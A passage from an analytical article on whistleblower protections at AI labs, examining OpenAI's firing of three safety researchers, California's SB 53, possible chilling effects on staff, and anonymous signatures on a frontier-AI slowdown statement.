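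SB 53 might not help them much in such a case. All three probably count as covered employees, but the law does not list METR, Redwood or rival labs as recipients of protected disclosures. Korbak would have had clearer protection for reporting a serious danger to the attorney general than for discussing it with the investigators his employer had invited in.

### Whether the firings silenced others

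Korbak and colleagues wrote that the firings, and OpenAI's statements about them, had made their former coworkers afraid to speak up or work with outside groups as before. They are well placed to hear from those coworkers, but they are also parties to the dispute, and they named no current employee who had held something back. Wang wrote on X that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next, without being told why".

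Their argument does not assume that OpenAI acted in bad faith. If employees cannot tell which conversation led to Korbak losing his job, their safest course is to have fewer conversations. The reported phone checks increase the risk for anyone who talks to outsiders, including people who share nothing secret. An employee who wanted to warn a rival lab about a flaw would have the same worry, even if both companies' lawyers had approved the channel.

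Some evidence points the other way. NPR reports that, the day before the letter appeared, an unnamed research leader wrote in an internal memo that OpenAI "strongly" agreed with the three researchers' recommendations and did not fire people for raising concerns. The company also kept working with METR, although the researchers had feared it would stop, and went ahead with embedded assessments in November. The assessments were narrower than promised, as the researchers had also feared, but nothing published shows that the firings were the reason. These decisions show that OpenAI's leaders still wanted outside evaluation, but not how freely its staff talk to the evaluators.

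Employees can also speak up without much effect. Two OpenAI employees privately warned executives months before the Hugging Face break-in that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to the House Democrats' letter, which cites The New York Times. The executives reportedly answered that testing had to move quickly for the models to ship on time. OpenAI's August reply to Casar's first letter about the incident did not mention these warnings, and the people who could have held the company to account learned of them only through the press.

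OpenAI's directors are in the best position to measure a chilling effect. SB 53 entitles them to regular information about reports made through the company's anonymous channel, so they could compare the number of reports before and after October. A drop would be a warning sign, although it could also mean there was less to report. They could also ask METR whether staff have become slower to answer its questions.

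### Signing without a name

Employees who fear retaliation can speak anonymously. Six of the 13 signatories of the Right to Warn letter withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Two years later, lab employees signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement on a slowdown. By July 28, 2026, it had 1,134 employee signatures, 867 named and 267 anonymous, according to akrolsmir's copy of the list (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). The signatories included 533 employees of Anthropic, 330 of OpenAI, 191 of Google and 62 of Meta.

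Signing was fairly safe, since the statement revealed no company's secrets and Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division had signed it. Yet almost a quarter of the signatories stayed anonymous. Some may have feared their managers, while others may have wanted to avoid strangers' attention or trouble with a future employer. Wang signed under her own name about two months before OpenAI fired her, but many colleagues who also signed by name kept their jobs, so her signature is poor evidence of why she was fired.

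The list gives only an employer for each anonymous signatory. This shows that concern about the pace of AI extends beyond the people willing to be named, but a legislator cannot call "Anonymous, Meta" to testify or find out whether that person works on AI models. Only 70 signatories, named or not, added a public comment. The rest only expressed agreement with the statement and did not describe anything they had seen at work.

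Anonymity often gives the least protection to the employees with the most useful information. It protects people who report a failure less than those who express a widely shared opinion, because fewer people could be the source. If only four engineers knew about a failure, their employer may check all four phones. The Chatham House Rule protects speakers less in a small field for the same reason.

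The list could still help outsiders judge whether the October firings frightened people. OpenAI signatories had risen from 330 to 394 by the time of the three researchers' letter. It would support the researchers' claim if employees who signed after the firings hid their names much more often than those who signed in the summer, and the same did not happen at Anthropic or Google.
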